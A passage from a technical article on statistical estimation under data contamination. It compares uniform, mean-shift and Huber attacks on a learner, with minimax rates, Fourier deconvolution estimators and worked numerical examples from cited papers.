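| 0.3 | 7,000 | 4,900 | 16,333 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 0.7 | 3,000 | 900 | 1,286 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 100 | 111 |

For a data space of volume 1, the published bound exceeds n until ε reaches about 0.38, and it improves on (1 − ε)n only above ε = ½. In general, this second threshold is Vol/(1 + Vol), so a larger data space requires a larger share of false data before the bound improves on (1 − ε)n. Beatson and colleagues acknowledge that the useful range depends on the volume.

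There is a more basic problem with the squared TV. Under the uniform attack, both mixture densities are at least ε/Vol everywhere. The log-ratio log(p₁/p₂) is therefore at most (1 − ε)|f₁ − f₂| · Vol/ε in size. Multiplying by p₁ − p₂ and integrating gives

KL(P₁‖P₂) + KL(P₂‖P₁) ≤ ((1 − ε)² / ε) · Vol · ∫(f₁ − f₂)²

This bound is correct, but its final integral is not TV squared. When Vol = 1, the integral is at least four times TV squared, and it can be far larger when the candidates differ only on a small set. For the pair with the two short intervals, TV squared is 0.0001 and the integral is 0.02. At ε = ½, the true symmetrised KL for this pair is about 0.0051, but the published theorem gives an upper bound of 0.00005, or 0.0002 if TV is defined without the ½.

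Changing the units also shows the error. Recording lengths in metres instead of centimetres divides Vol by 100 but doesn't change KL or TV, so the published bound would become a hundred times stricter for the same data. In the corrected version, the integral grows by the same factor by which Vol shrinks. The squared form holds, with 2k in place of Vol, when the data can take only k distinct values.

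The effective sample size for the uniform attack can be too low, unlike the published figure for the mimic attack. Suppose the data space is [0, 1] but both candidates lie within an interval 0.001 wide. Then 99.9% of the uniform false samples fall outside that interval, and the learner discards them. At ε = 0.8, nearly 2,000 of 10,000 samples remain useful, but the formula gives 500. K accounts for this, because here it is at least 1,000, which brings the limit close to (1 − ε)n.

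### The link to local differential privacy

The theorem on the uniform attack adapts a result about local differential privacy, where people randomise their own records before sharing them. Duchi and colleagues require that any two true records produce any given report with probabilities that differ by a factor of at most e^λ. The privacy parameter λ (which they call α) gives people plausible deniability when it is small.

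False data can provide the same protection. Suppose a record takes one of k values, and with probability ε a uniformly random value replaces it. The probability of a given report then differs by a factor of at most 1 + k(1 − ε)/ε between any two true values of the record. Reaching λ = 1 requires an ε of about 0.54 for a yes-or-no question and about 0.98 for a question with 100 possible answers.

Single records lose their protection when the data are continuous, because an honest record such as 0.73194 passes through unaltered and could hardly have come from any other true value. Beatson and colleagues describe their setting as locally private by nature, but the ratio they bound, ((1 − ε)f + εg)/(εg), compares distributions rather than individual records. Mixing in G hides which candidate is true, but not the value of a particular honest record.

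This is also why the squared TV is valid in the privacy theorem. A locally private randomiser produces any given report with similar probability whatever the true record is, so a difference between F₁ and F₂ on a few values is spread over all the reports. Injecting false samples doesn't change the honest ones, so the difference stays concentrated on those few values.

Duchi and colleagues prove that, for λ up to 22/35, the effective sample size in Le Cam's and Fano's bounds is at most 4λ²n. At λ = 0.1, 10,000 private reports count as at most 400 clean records. In many d-dimensional problems the loss is greater, and the effective sample size is of order nλ²/d.

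Conversely, *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (Balle, Bell and colleagues, 2019) shows that every local randomiser is equivalent to a mixture in which the report comes, with some probability, from a fixed distribution independent of the true record, and otherwise depends on that record. According to *The Role of Interactivity in Local Differential Privacy* (2019), the probability of drawing from the fixed distribution is at least e^(−λ), which is about 90% at λ = 0.1. If we treat this probability as ε, then (1 − ε)² is about λ² for small λ, which matches the privacy loss up to a constant.

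In one protocol that Balle and colleagues analyse, each person reports their true value with probability 1 − ε and a uniformly random one otherwise, so the data's owners produce the same mixture as the uniform attack. Everyone knows the randomiser, so the collector is normally an informed learner. The collector subtracts the expected contribution of the random reports and divides by 1 − ε, which puts a factor of 1/(1 − ε)² into the mean squared error.

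Contamination has a different effect when its source is unknown. In *On robustness and local differential privacy*, Li, Berrett and Yu (2022) study data that an attacker contaminates before people randomise them for privacy. In their lower bound for choosing between two candidates, privacy multiplies the sample size n by a constant times λ², while the unknown contamination subtracts a fixed ε/(1 − ε) from the total variation distance (TV) between the candidates. More data can compensate for the privacy noise, but it can't help if the contamination has reduced the TV to zero.

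### Estimating a mean and a regression line

Beatson and colleagues apply the uniform attack to estimating a mean between −1 and 1, when the average of X² is at most 1. They conclude that the worst-case squared error is at least a constant times

√ε / ((1 − ε)√n)

up to a maximum that does not depend on n. On clean data the sample average has a squared error of at most 1/n. At n = 10,000 this is the difference between an error of order 0.01 and one of 0.0001, far more than a constant factor in sample size.

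The proof uses candidates from Duchi and colleagues whose samples are almost always zero but occasionally very large in magnitude. For example, let X be zero 99% of the time and otherwise +10 under one candidate and −10 under the other, so that the means are +0.1 and −0.1. Among 10,000 clean samples, about 100 are non-zero, and all of them have the same sign. Now suppose half of the 10,000 samples are false, drawn evenly from −10, 0 and +10. If the true mean is +0.1, the expected counts are 1,717 samples at +10 and 1,667 at −10, a gap of 50 with a typical fluctuation of 58. The learner therefore can't reliably determine the sign of the mean, and a squared error of about 0.01 is realistic.

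But the slow rate continues only if the rare values, and therefore the data space, grow like the fourth root of n. For data between −1 and 1 with half the samples uniform, dividing the average by 1 − ε gives a squared error of at most 2.7/n. Duchi and colleagues find the same difference under local privacy, where the error is of order 1/√(nλ²) when only the variance is bounded and of order 1/(nλ²) when the data themselves are bounded.

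The regression result concerns a linear model with d coefficients, a fixed table of inputs and noise no larger than σ. Beatson and colleagues state that when the input columns are orthogonal and suitably scaled, the squared error is at least σ²dε/((1 − ε)²n), up to a constant. Comparing this with the rate for clean data, σ²d/n, suggests an effective sample size of n(1 − ε)²/ε. They take the volume to be at most 1, although responses between −1 and 1 fill an interval of length 2.

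This proof also follows Duchi and colleagues, who use uniform noise. The response distributions under two candidate lines are then shifted uniforms that differ only at the ends, and the squared bound fails for such pairs. Smoother noise would restore a bound of order σ²d/((1 − ε)n), but not the published dependence on ε.

The published factor also understates the effective sample size when the noise is small. With σ = 0.05, only about 5% of uniform false responses fall within σ of the true line. Once the learner has a rough estimate of the line, it can discard nearly all the others. At ε = 0.9 and n = 10,000, roughly 1,000 honest responses and 450 false ones remain. Together they are as informative as several hundred clean responses, whereas the formula gives 111, or 222 with the correct length.

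### False data as self-protection

Beatson and colleagues give privacy as the second motive for their work. In the usual form of differential privacy, people hand over their real data and trust an organisation to add the noise. Beatson and colleagues point out that organisations collect much data without people's knowledge, and that in 2016 no law required them to use such methods. Users who need an answer from a service must submit some genuine data and may not see everything the service records, but they can still add fabricated queries or uncharacteristic activity.

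If the service knows how the user fabricates data, the fabrication mostly just delays what the service learns. Suppose half of a user's activity is fabricated. When the service can recognise the fabricated half, it needs twice as many records to learn the user's income bracket as it would without fabrication. When the fabricated activity is an even mix of what people in the candidate brackets do, it needs about four times as many. A service that records activity every day will eventually collect enough. In a survey with local privacy, each person may contribute only one randomised answer, and the collector learns about the population while remaining unsure about the individual. Here the service wants to learn about the individual, and every new record helps.

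The user gains much more by hiding the source. Consistently imitating one rival bracket in half of the activity is equivalent to the swap at ε = ½, which the learner cannot undo however many records it collects.

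## When the learner does not know which rivals were used

The swap and the attack from a known source both cut the effective sample size to a fraction of n. For a given contamination rate, that fraction stays the same as n grows, so doubling the data doubles the evidence. This no longer holds when the attacker can secretly choose rivals from a whole family.

### One unknown rival

Suppose the clean data are Gaussian with variance one and mean θ, which could be any real number. The attacker picks one rival mean η and draws every false sample from the Gaussian centred there. The learner knows ε, which is below one half, but not η.

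If the learner knew η, it could correct the average for the false samples, and its error would shrink like 1/√n as usual. Without η, it has to work from the moments of the data:

average = (1 − ε)θ + εη

variance = 1 + ε(1 − ε)(η − θ)²

third central moment = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)(η − θ)³

The average gives one equation in two unknowns, θ and η. The variance depends on the square of the distance between them, so it gives the size of that distance but not its direction. This leaves the learner with two solutions, one with the rival above the true mean and one with it below. The third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean) shows which is right, because the data have a slightly longer tail on the rival's side. But it depends on the cube of the distance, so a rival close to the true mean leaves very little evidence of its direction.

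To measure how little, take two settings that are mirror images of each other:

- The true mean is −h and the rival mean is +h(1 − ε)/ε.
- The true mean is +h and the rival mean is −h(1 − ε)/ε.

The overall average is zero in both, and reflection leaves the variance unchanged. The third moments are +ch³ and −ch³, where c = (1 − ε)(1 − 2ε)/ε². For distributions this similar, the KL divergence per sample is roughly the squared gap between the third moments, divided by twice the variance with which one sample measures that moment. This variance is 6 for a standard Gaussian, so

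KL ≈ (2ch³)² / 12 = c²h⁶ / 3

By Le Cam's method, the learner cannot reliably tell the two settings apart as long as n times this KL stays below a constant, which allows h to be of order n^(−1/6). The learner's worst-case error therefore cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/6), compared with n^(−1/2) for clean data.

Suppose a learner has a million samples, with ε = 0.3, and must tell two settings apart. In the first, the true mean is −0.075 and the rival mean is +0.175. In the second, the signs are reversed. The true means are 0.15 standard deviations apart, which on clean data would be 150 times the standard error of the average. Under attack, the two settings produce data with the same mean and variance, and their third moments differ by 0.0026. The standard error of the third moment, estimated from a million samples, is about 0.0025. Even the best test therefore picks the wrong setting about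 30% of the time, as it would with about 50 clean samples.

The next table gives the distance between the two true means at which the best test is wrong 31% of the time, again for ε = 0.3. The last two columns compare the effective sample size with the sample size the swap would leave.

| Samples n | Distance, clean data | Distance, one unknown rival | Effective sample size, unknown rival | Effective sample size, swap |
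|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 10 | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 46 | 160,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.068 | 216 | 16,000,000 |

The effective sample size now grows like the cube root of n. Halving the error takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times on clean data.

The swap is milder because the attacker can only draw false samples from the other candidate. With true means of ±0.075, the swap at ε = 0.3 moves the averages of the data to ±0.03, which a million samples separate easily. An attacker who can choose any rival in the family can pick one with a mean of 0.175 instead of 0.075, so that the false samples completely cancel the difference in the averages.

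A learner can match the n^(−1/6) rate, at least when the rival lies within a known range. If the third moment clearly shows which side the rival is on, the learner can estimate θ accurately from the first two moments. If it does not, the rival must be within a distance of order n^(−1/6), and the plain average is off by only ε times that distance. So in the worst case, the learner does about as well by ignoring the attack and reporting the average.

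### Support from the theory of mixtures

The calculation covers one pair of settings, but work on mixtures has found the same exponent in general. In *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation*, Heinrich and Kahn (2015) study a learner who must recover the component means and their weights. They measure error by the average distance the estimated weight would have to move to match the true mixture. If the learner allows for m components and the truth is close to a mixture of only m₀, the best possible rate is n^(−1/(4(m − m₀) + 2)). For two components that nearly merge into one, this rate is n^(−1/6).

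Their result corrected a 1995 theorem by Chen, which gave the rate as n^(−1/4) for any number of components. Chen's proof did not account for separate components converging to the same point, as the true mean and a nearby rival do here.

Heinrich and Kahn illustrate the slow rate with two mixtures. One has equal weights at −2a and +2a, and the other has weight 4/5 at −a and 1/5 at +4a, where a = n^(−1/6). They have the same mean and variance, and their third moments differ by only 12/√n, so no test can reliably separate them. But their weights differ, so a learner who knew the contamination rate ε could rule one out. The mirror-image pair has weights 1 − ε and ε in both settings, so knowing ε does not help the learner tell them apart.

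Wu and Yang (2018), in *Optimal estimation of Gaussian mixtures via denoised method of moments*, give the rate for k Gaussian components with a known common variance as n^(−1/(4k − 2)), which is again n^(−1/6) for k = 2. They also prove that when two mixtures agree in their first two moments, the divergence between them is at most of the order of the sixth power of the spread of the means, the same power as in the KL calculation. If the learner does not know the variance either, the rate for two components slows to n^(−1/8).

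Solving the moment equations directly often fails. When the rival is extremely close, the sample variance is below 1 almost half the time, and in that case no real distance satisfies the second equation. Wu and Yang therefore replace the estimated moments with the nearest set that some distribution of means could have, then solve the equations. Their method attains the optimal rates, and in their experiments with 5,000 samples it ran about 15 times faster than the usual iterative fitting procedure, with similar accuracy.

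The problem gets harder with more components. With three, the exponent drops to 1/10. Heinrich and Kahn point out that moving three components ten times closer together can multiply the data needed to tell two such mixtures apart by 10¹⁰.

These are all worst-case rates, in which the attacker moves the rival closer as the data set grows. If the rival is fixed, the learner eventually overcomes the attack. With the rival a quarter of a standard deviation from the true mean and ε = 0.3, the error rate is still the 30% given above at a million samples, but it falls to about 2% at sixteen million. Heinrich and Kahn show that for any fixed mixture the estimation error eventually shrinks like n^(−1/2), though this can take an extremely large number of samples when the components are close. An attacker who knows roughly how much data the learner will collect can choose a rival close enough to keep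 the error rate high at that sample size.

### A separate rival for every false sample

The attacker can draw false samples from more than one rival. In mean-shift contamination, each false sample comes from a shifted copy of the clean distribution, and the shift can differ from sample to sample.

The model comes from multiple testing, where no one is deliberately poisoning the data. A geneticist may test a very large number of genetic variants for a link to a disease and get one score per variant. Scores for variants with no effect should centre on zero, but correlations between the tests can move that centre, so the statistician Bradley Efron proposed estimating it from the scores themselves. Variants with a real effect then act as the false samples, each shifted by its own effect size. They can make up a large share of the data, because many traits depend on a great many variants with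 small effects.

*Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (Kotekal and Gao, 2024) gives the best possible accuracy for estimating the centre without assuming anything about the shifts. When k of the n samples are false, so that ε = k/n, the best possible squared error falls into four regimes. The formulas omit constant factors, which the examples set to 1.

| Number of false samples k | Squared error, in units of the noise variance | Example with n = 1,000,000 | Typical error in the example |
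|---|---|---|---|
| Up to √n | 1/n | k = 500 | 0.001 |
| √n to n/4 | ε² / (1 + log(nε²)) | k = 100,000 | 0.031 |
| n/4 to n/2 − √n | 1 / (1 + log(n(1 − 2ε)²)) | k = 400,000 | 0.29 |
| n/2 − √n to n/2 | 1 + log(1/(n(1 − 2ε)²)) | k = 499,900 | 2.1 |

Up to about √n false samples do no more harm than ordinary sampling error. Beyond that, until close to half the samples are false, the error still goes to zero as the data set grows (consistent estimation), but only at a logarithmic rate. Even closer to half, the error doesn't go to zero. Kotekal and Gao prove that consistent estimation is possible exactly when n/2 − k grows faster than √n. The honest samples outnumber the false ones by n − 2k, and once that lead is no larger than √n, random fluctuations in the data can hide it.

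Any fixed contamination rate below one half meets the condition. This is already better than Huber contamination, where a fixed rate leaves an error floor of order ε. The improvement is small in practice, though. In the second regime, the effective sample size is of the order of

n_eff = (1 + log(nε²)) / ε²

At n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1 this is about 1,000. Collecting ten times as much data adds only 230 to it, and a trillion samples would bring it to about 2,400.

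Even 1,000 is too high, because the formula ignores constants. An attacker who can use a separate rival for each sample can also use the same one throughout, and at these values the mirror-image pair alone limits the effective sample size to about 380. For a fixed contamination rate, the effective sample size grows in proportion to n under the swap, like n^(1/3) with one secret rival, and like log n when every false sample can have its own rival. Being able to use many rivals therefore helps the attacker more as n grows, since n^(1/3) soon outgrows log n.

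### How a learner can undo the noise

The error goes to zero even though the false means are arbitrary and can be almost as numerous as the honest samples. This is possible because every sample, honest or false, is a mean plus Gaussian noise of a known shape, so a plot of the data is a blurred picture of the means. Without the blur, the true mean would be a single spike containing a share 1 − ε of the total, and the false means would divide the remaining ε. Since ε is below one half, the true mean is the only value that contains more than half the total.

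Fourier analysis removes the blur. Choose a frequency ω and wrap the number line around a circle of radius one, so that a sample X lands at the angle ωX. In complex numbers, this point is e^(iωX). The average position of all the points, taken as a function of ω, is the characteristic function of the data. Because the noise is independent of the means, its contribution multiplies theirs:

E[e^(iωX)] = e^(−ω²/2) · [ (1 − ε)e^(iωθ) + εq(ω) ]

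Here q(ω) is the average position of the false means on the circle. The attacker controls q(ω), but it is at most one unit from the centre because the circle has radius one. The factor e^(−ω²/2) comes from Gaussian noise with variance one.

Kotekal and Gao's estimator works as follows:

1. For each frequency up to a limit τ, compute the average of e^(iωX) over the samples.
2. Divide by e^(−ω²/2) to undo the noise.
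3. For a candidate mean μ, rotate the result back by the angle ωμ. If μ is the true mean, the honest samples now contribute exactly 1 − ε, and the false ones add something of size at most ε. Apart from sampling error, the result lies in a disc of radius ε around the point 1 − ε.
4. Measure how far outside this disc the result falls at the worst frequency, and choose the μ for which this distance is smallest.

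A wrong candidate fails at some frequency. If μ differs from θ by r, then at ω = π/r the honest samples' contribution is rotated half a turn, to −(1 − ε). The false samples can move the total by at most ε, so it lies at least 2(1 − 2ε) outside the disc. This distance is positive whenever ε is below one half, whatever the false means are.

Earlier Fourier methods were more fragile. Cai and Jin (2010) estimate the true mean from the data at one high frequency. Their method works if the false means are spread smoothly enough that q(ω) approaches zero there, but an attacker can prevent this by concentrating the false means on a few values. Kotekal and Gao don't need this assumption because they allow for any q(ω) within its limits. They fit one complex number per frequency instead of k separate false means, so a simple grid search can compute the estimate. They also extend the method to learners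 who know neither the variance nor k, without worsening the rate.

### Why the noise is so expensive to undo

Averaging n points on the circle leaves a sampling error of about 1/√n, and dividing by e^(−ω²/2) multiplies this error by e^(ω²/2). This factor is about 7 at ω = 2, about 3,000 at ω = 4, and about 66 million at ω = 6.

Small errors in the mean only show up at high frequencies. If μ is wrong by r, the honest samples are out of place by an angle of ωr, and false samples can explain away a small angle. Only when ωr exceeds roughly 2ε/(1 − ε) is the displacement too large for them to fake. At ε = 0.1 this requires a frequency of about 0.22/r. The sampling error after division is then as large as the entire signal unless n exceeds e^(ω²), which comes to:

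- about 140 samples for an error of 0.1
- about 400 million for an error of 0.05
- about 3 × 10³⁴ for an error of 0.025

For a fixed contamination rate, the number of samples needed for an error of r is exponential in 1/r², so halving the target error raises the required number to its fourth power. With a million samples, the highest useful frequency is about 3.7, so at ε = 0.1 the method cannot be relied on to detect errors much smaller than 0.06.

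A better estimator could improve the constants but not the exponential growth, because the attacker can exploit the same weakness. To prove their lower bound, Kotekal and Gao take two settings with true means −h and +h, and choose the false means so that both settings have the same characteristic function at every frequency up to τ. At each frequency ω, the false samples must cancel a difference of 2(1 − ε)sin(ωh), and those from the two settings together can contribute at most 2ε. So the cancellation works for frequencies up to about ε/h. The settings differ above τ, but the noise has almost wiped out the signal there.

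This extends the single-rival trick. Matching the first few moments of two distributions makes their characteristic functions nearly equal around frequency zero. One rival is enough to match the mean and variance. With unlimited rivals, the attacker can make the functions agree exactly over a band of frequencies.

Kotekal and Gao had to refine the construction for contamination rates near one half. In the refined version, τ² is proportional to log(1 + nε²(1 − 2ε)²), where the factor (1 − 2ε)² from the swap is now inside a logarithm.

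### Many dimensions

For data with d coordinates, a learner could apply the one-dimensional method along many directions and combine the results to estimate the true mean. This needs about d · 2^(O(1/r²)) samples, where O(·) hides constant factors, which is close to the fewest possible. However, it takes too much computing time when d is large, because the number of directions grows exponentially with d.

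*Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm for this problem whose running time is polynomial in d and the number of samples. It tolerates contamination rates up to 0.49 and does not need the rate as an input. Up to logarithmic factors, it uses d/r² samples (with a slightly larger exponent on r) plus 2^(O(1/r²)). Undoing the noise still requires the exponential term, but that term is now added to the one containing d instead of being multiplied by d.

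The algorithm reduces the number of dimensions before deblurring. It starts with a standard robust method's rough estimate, which is off by at most a constant, and measures all samples from that point. It then has to find the direction and size of the remaining error.

If every sample counted equally, the learner could look for directions in which the data vary more than the noise alone would explain. The direction of the leftover error would be among them, because the honest samples guarantee some excess variation there and false samples can only add to it. But false samples far from the rough estimate could also create excess variation in a great many other directions. The algorithm limits how many by giving each sample a weight that falls off exponentially with its squared distance from the rough estimate.

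The learner keeps the directions with large excess variation, discards the rest and repeats the process. Early rounds reduce the dimension from d to about √d, up to factors that depend on r. Later rounds use a steeper weighting, which requires more samples but reduces the dimension to about 1/r². This is low enough for Diakonikolas and colleagues to search in every direction with the one-dimensional Fourier estimator. The search takes time exponential in 1/r², but the number of samples is already exponential in 1/r².

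### Noise of other shapes

The exponential sample requirement comes from the Gaussian noise. A Gaussian density is very smooth, so its characteristic function decays fast and is very small at high frequencies. The Laplace density has a sharp peak at its center, and its characteristic function, 1/(1 + ω²), decays much more slowly. Kotekal and Gao show that the same estimator, dividing by this function instead, has a squared error of at most a constant times ε/((1 − 2ε)√n). With a million samples and ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.000125 if the constant is 1, compared with about 0.001 from the Gaussian formula. The ratio between the two grows quickly with n.

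They left open how the number of samples needed depends on the noise in general. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) largely settled this question in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*. To rule out an error of r, the learner needs a frequency that meets two conditions, which they call a frequency witness. First, the frequency, in cycles per unit of length, multiplied by r must be at least about ε away from the nearest whole number, because otherwise the false samples can fake the displacement. Second, the characteristic function of the noise must be reasonably large at that frequency, so that dividing by it does not greatly magnify the sampling error.

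Let δ be the size of the characteristic function at the best such frequency, for whichever error of at least r is hardest to detect. The learner then needs at most about d/δ² samples, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on ε, and at least some power of 1/δ. The table below lists the bounds for particular noise shapes. The lower bounds are for one dimension, and the last column sets d = 1 and all constants to 1.

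| Noise | Samples that suffice | Samples that every learner needs | Samples that suffice at ε = 0.1, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | d · exp(O(ε²/r²)) | exp(Ω(ε²/r²)) | about 10⁴³ |
| Laplace | d · ε²/r⁴ | (ε/r)^(1/2) | 1,000,000 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1/r | (ε/r)^(1/6) | 100 |
| Sum of m such uniforms | (O(ε/r))^(2m) / ε² | (ε/r)^((2m − 1)/6) | 1,000,000 for m = 2 |

(Ω(·) means at least a constant multiple of what is in the brackets.)

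The uniform distribution requires the fewest samples because its edges are sharp, and sharp edges show up at high frequencies. Adding uniforms together smooths the edges, and each one added increases the number of samples needed. For Gaussian noise, the upper and lower bounds are both exponential in ε²/r². For the other shapes, the two bounds are far apart. At ε = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the lower bound for Laplace noise is about three samples. The table therefore establishes that Gaussian noise requires exponentially many samples and that the others do not, but it leaves open exactly how many the others require.

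Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, approached the same problem at about the same time, with more attention to computing time. They call their adversary "noise-oblivious" because it fixes all the means before the noise is added. Dividing the data's characteristic function by that of the noise leaves a sum of pure waves, one for each mean, and the true mean's wave has the largest amplitude. Their algorithm identifies the waves with a method from signal processing, working along random directions and then combining the results.

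For Laplace noise, the number of samples and the running time are polynomial in d and 1/r, provided the contamination rate is below some small constant. For Gaussian noise in one dimension, the estimator used by Kalavasis and colleagues needs 2^(O(1/r²)) samples, as expected. They note that this estimator first appeared in a 2023 master's thesis by Li, a co-author, and that the 2025 algorithm for many dimensions uses it as a component.

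The two papers from 2026 have complementary weaknesses. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the method of Kalavasis and colleagues would need 2^(O(d/r²)) samples for Gaussian noise in d dimensions, where d · 2^(O(1/r²)) are enough. Its guarantee also requires the noise's characteristic function to stay away from zero over a whole range of frequencies, so the stated theorem does not cover uniform noise, whose characteristic function has zeros. A learner that looks for a witness skips the zeros and uses the frequencies between them. But in high dimensions this learner has to search a grid of exponential size, so it needs fewer samples and more computing time.

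For some noise shapes, no witness exists. Diakonikolas and colleagues give the example of a density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², which has a central peak and ever smaller ripples on both sides. Its characteristic function falls in a straight line from 1 at frequency zero to 0 at one turn per unit, and stays at 0 for all higher frequencies. To detect an error of r, the learner needs a frequency of at least about ε/r. When r is smaller than ε, that frequency is above 1, where the data contain no signal. The attacker can then choose the false means so that two different true means produce identical data.

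This leaves an error floor of about ε, even though every false sample is a shifted copy of an honest one. It also refutes Kotekal and Gao's conjecture that, for every known noise shape, a learner could improve on the Huber rate by using higher and higher frequencies as the data set grows.

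## False samples from outside the learner's family

With Gaussian data, even an attacker who uses a separate rival for every false sample can only slow the learner down, because each false sample is still a mean plus Gaussian noise. Huber contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, removes that restriction. A share 1 − ε of the data still comes from the true distribution F, but the rest comes from a distribution Q that the attacker chooses freely and the learner does not know. The attacker can choose Q so that different Gaussian means produce data with the same distribution, which leaves an error that no amount of data can remove.

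### When two candidates become indistinguishable

Suppose the attacker uses Q₁ when F₁ is true and Q₂ when F₂ is true. The learner has no way to tell the candidates apart if

(1 − ε)F₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)F₂ + εQ₂

Distributions Q₁ and Q₂ that satisfy this equation exist exactly when

TV(F₁, F₂) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

The condition is necessary because the equation, written in terms of densities, rearranges to (1 − ε)(f₁ − f₂) = ε(q₂ − q₁). Taking absolute values, integrating and halving gives (1 − ε) · TV(F₁, F₂) = ε · TV(Q₁, Q₂). The right side is at most ε, because no TV exceeds 1.

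For the other direction, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, construct the false distributions explicitly. Let t be the TV between F₁ and F₂, and write (x)⁺ for x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The functions (f₂ − f₁)⁺ and (f₁ − f₂)⁺ both integrate to t, so dividing by t turns them into densities:

q₁ = (f₂ − f₁)⁺ / t

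q₂ = (f₁ − f₂)⁺ / t

If ε/(1 − ε) equals t exactly, then εq₁ = (1 − ε)(f₂ − f₁)⁺, and the data under F₁ have density

(1 − ε) · [f₁ + (f₂ − f₁)⁺] = (1 − ε) · max(f₁, f₂)

The same calculation for F₂ gives the same result. If ε is larger than necessary, the attacker draws the surplus "false" samples from the true distribution, which leaves the data unchanged.

### What the false samples look like

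When F₁ is true, the attacker uses false samples to make the data look as they would if F₂ were true and also under attack. Imitating the rival by sampling from F₂ would be an inefficient way to do this, because a sample from F₂ belongs to the part it shares with F₁ with probability 1 − t and comes from Q₁ only with probability t. The Huber attacker draws only from Q₁. The two attacks coincide when F₁ and F₂ never produce the same values, since then t = 1 and Q₁ is F₂. In that case, making the candidates indistinguishable requires ε = ½.

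Q₁ and Q₂ are usually not members of the hypothesis class. For two Gaussians with equal variance, q₁ is zero everywhere on F₁'s side of the midpoint, but a Gaussian density is never zero. But if F₁ and F₂ are coins and F₂ lands heads more often, then Q₁ is a coin that always lands heads and Q₂ is one that always lands tails. A class that contains every possible coin contains these two, so restricting the attacker to that class does not help the learner.

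For unit-variance Gaussians with ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. Two Gaussians have that total variation distance when their means are 0.28 apart, for example at −0.14 and +0.14. If the true mean is −0.14, the false samples are all positive, with an average of 1.26 and a peak near 1. Only about 1% of them exceed 3, so an outlier filter would find few of them. If the true mean is +0.14, the attacker uses the mirror image. In both cases the data have the same density, 0.9 times the higher of the two bell curves at each point, which is symmetric about zero and dips by about 1% in the middle. With a great deal of data, a learner could notice the dip and infer an attack, but still would not know which mean is true.

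Any estimate is therefore wrong by at least 0.14 for one of the two means. The same calculation at other rates gives:

| Contamination rate ε | Threshold ε/(1 − ε) | Largest gap between indistinguishable means | Error floor | Clean samples with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 6,200 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.13 | 0.066 | 230 |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 10 |
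| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 3 |

The last column is the limit on the effective sample size. With 10% false data, a billion samples give no better an estimate of the mean than 51 clean ones would.

For this attack to work, the attacker must know which candidate is true. If the attacker guesses wrong, the false samples fall on the true candidate's side and make it easier to identify. In the swap, a wrong guess only gives the learner clean data.

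### The modulus of continuity

The floor depends on how far apart two parameters can be while their distributions stay within the threshold. This quantity is the modulus of continuity:

ω(ε) = sup { L(θ₁, θ₂) : TV(P_θ₁, P_θ₂) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) }

L is the loss from mistaking one parameter for the other. For a Gaussian mean and squared error, ω is the square of the largest gap in the table, or about 6.3ε² for small ε. In *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, Chao and Dobriban (2023) credit Donoho and Liu with showing in 1988 that the modulus determines the minimax risk when the learner has unlimited data.

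Chen and colleagues add the finite sample. They prove that under Huber contamination the minimax risk is at least of the order of the clean risk or the modulus, whichever is larger. For a Gaussian mean in one dimension, this gives a squared error of order

1/n + ε²

and the median attains it. Its long-run error can be worked out exactly. The most damaging thing an attacker can do to the median is to put all the false samples far out on one side. In the limit of infinite data, the median then settles at a distance m from the true mean, where (1 − ε)Φ(m) = ½. At ε = 0.1 that makes m = 0.14, and at every rate below one half it equals the floor in the table. So with unlimited data no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median.

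The two terms of the rate are equal when ε is about 1/√n, so among 10,000 samples, about 100 false ones add no more error than ordinary sampling does. Kotekal and Gao found much the same for mean-shift contamination. For larger ε, the two models differ. Chen and colleagues note that under Huber contamination, consistent estimation of such a parameter requires ε to go to zero as the data set grows.

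*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) presents the larger of the two terms as the general form of the minimax rate. The general theorem gives only the lower bound, and Chen and colleagues prove a matching upper bound separately for each problem they study. When the attacker can instead move every observation slightly, Chao and Dobriban find that the modulus gives too weak a bound for locating a uniform distribution. Under the same attack, the sample mean is exactly optimal for estimating a Gaussian mean. *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024) extends the definition to problems where each parameter value allows a set of distributions.

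The floor can be larger than order ε when the attacker can concentrate all the false samples on the one place the learner cares about. Suppose the learner wants to estimate the height of a density at one point, and the density has smoothness β, so that a bump of height H must be at least about H^(1/β) wide. Adding such a bump changes the distribution by about H^(1 + 1/β) in TV. The attacker can hide the bump when this change is at most about ε, so H can be as large as ε^(β/(β + 1)). The squared error is then of order ε^(2β/(β + 1)), the rate in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data* (2017). With β = 1 and 1% false data, the error is of order 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a Gaussian mean.

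Regression has the same weakness. In *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, Zhao and Wan (2023) study an attacker who alters the labels of q out of N training points. The learner knows only that the true function has d inputs and a limited slope. Zhao and Wan construct two functions so close in TV that the attacker can make data from one look like data from the other. The error at the worst point is therefore at least of order (q/N)^(1/(d + 1)). If the attacker alters 1% of the labels and the constants are 1, this bound is 0.1 for one input and 0.63 for nine.

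### Why TV sets the floor and KL the sample size

To make two candidates identical, the attacker has to fill every region where one density falls short of the other. The number of false samples needed depends on the total shortfall, which is the TV, rather than on the KL divergence, which measures how strongly a single honest sample would have favoured one candidate.

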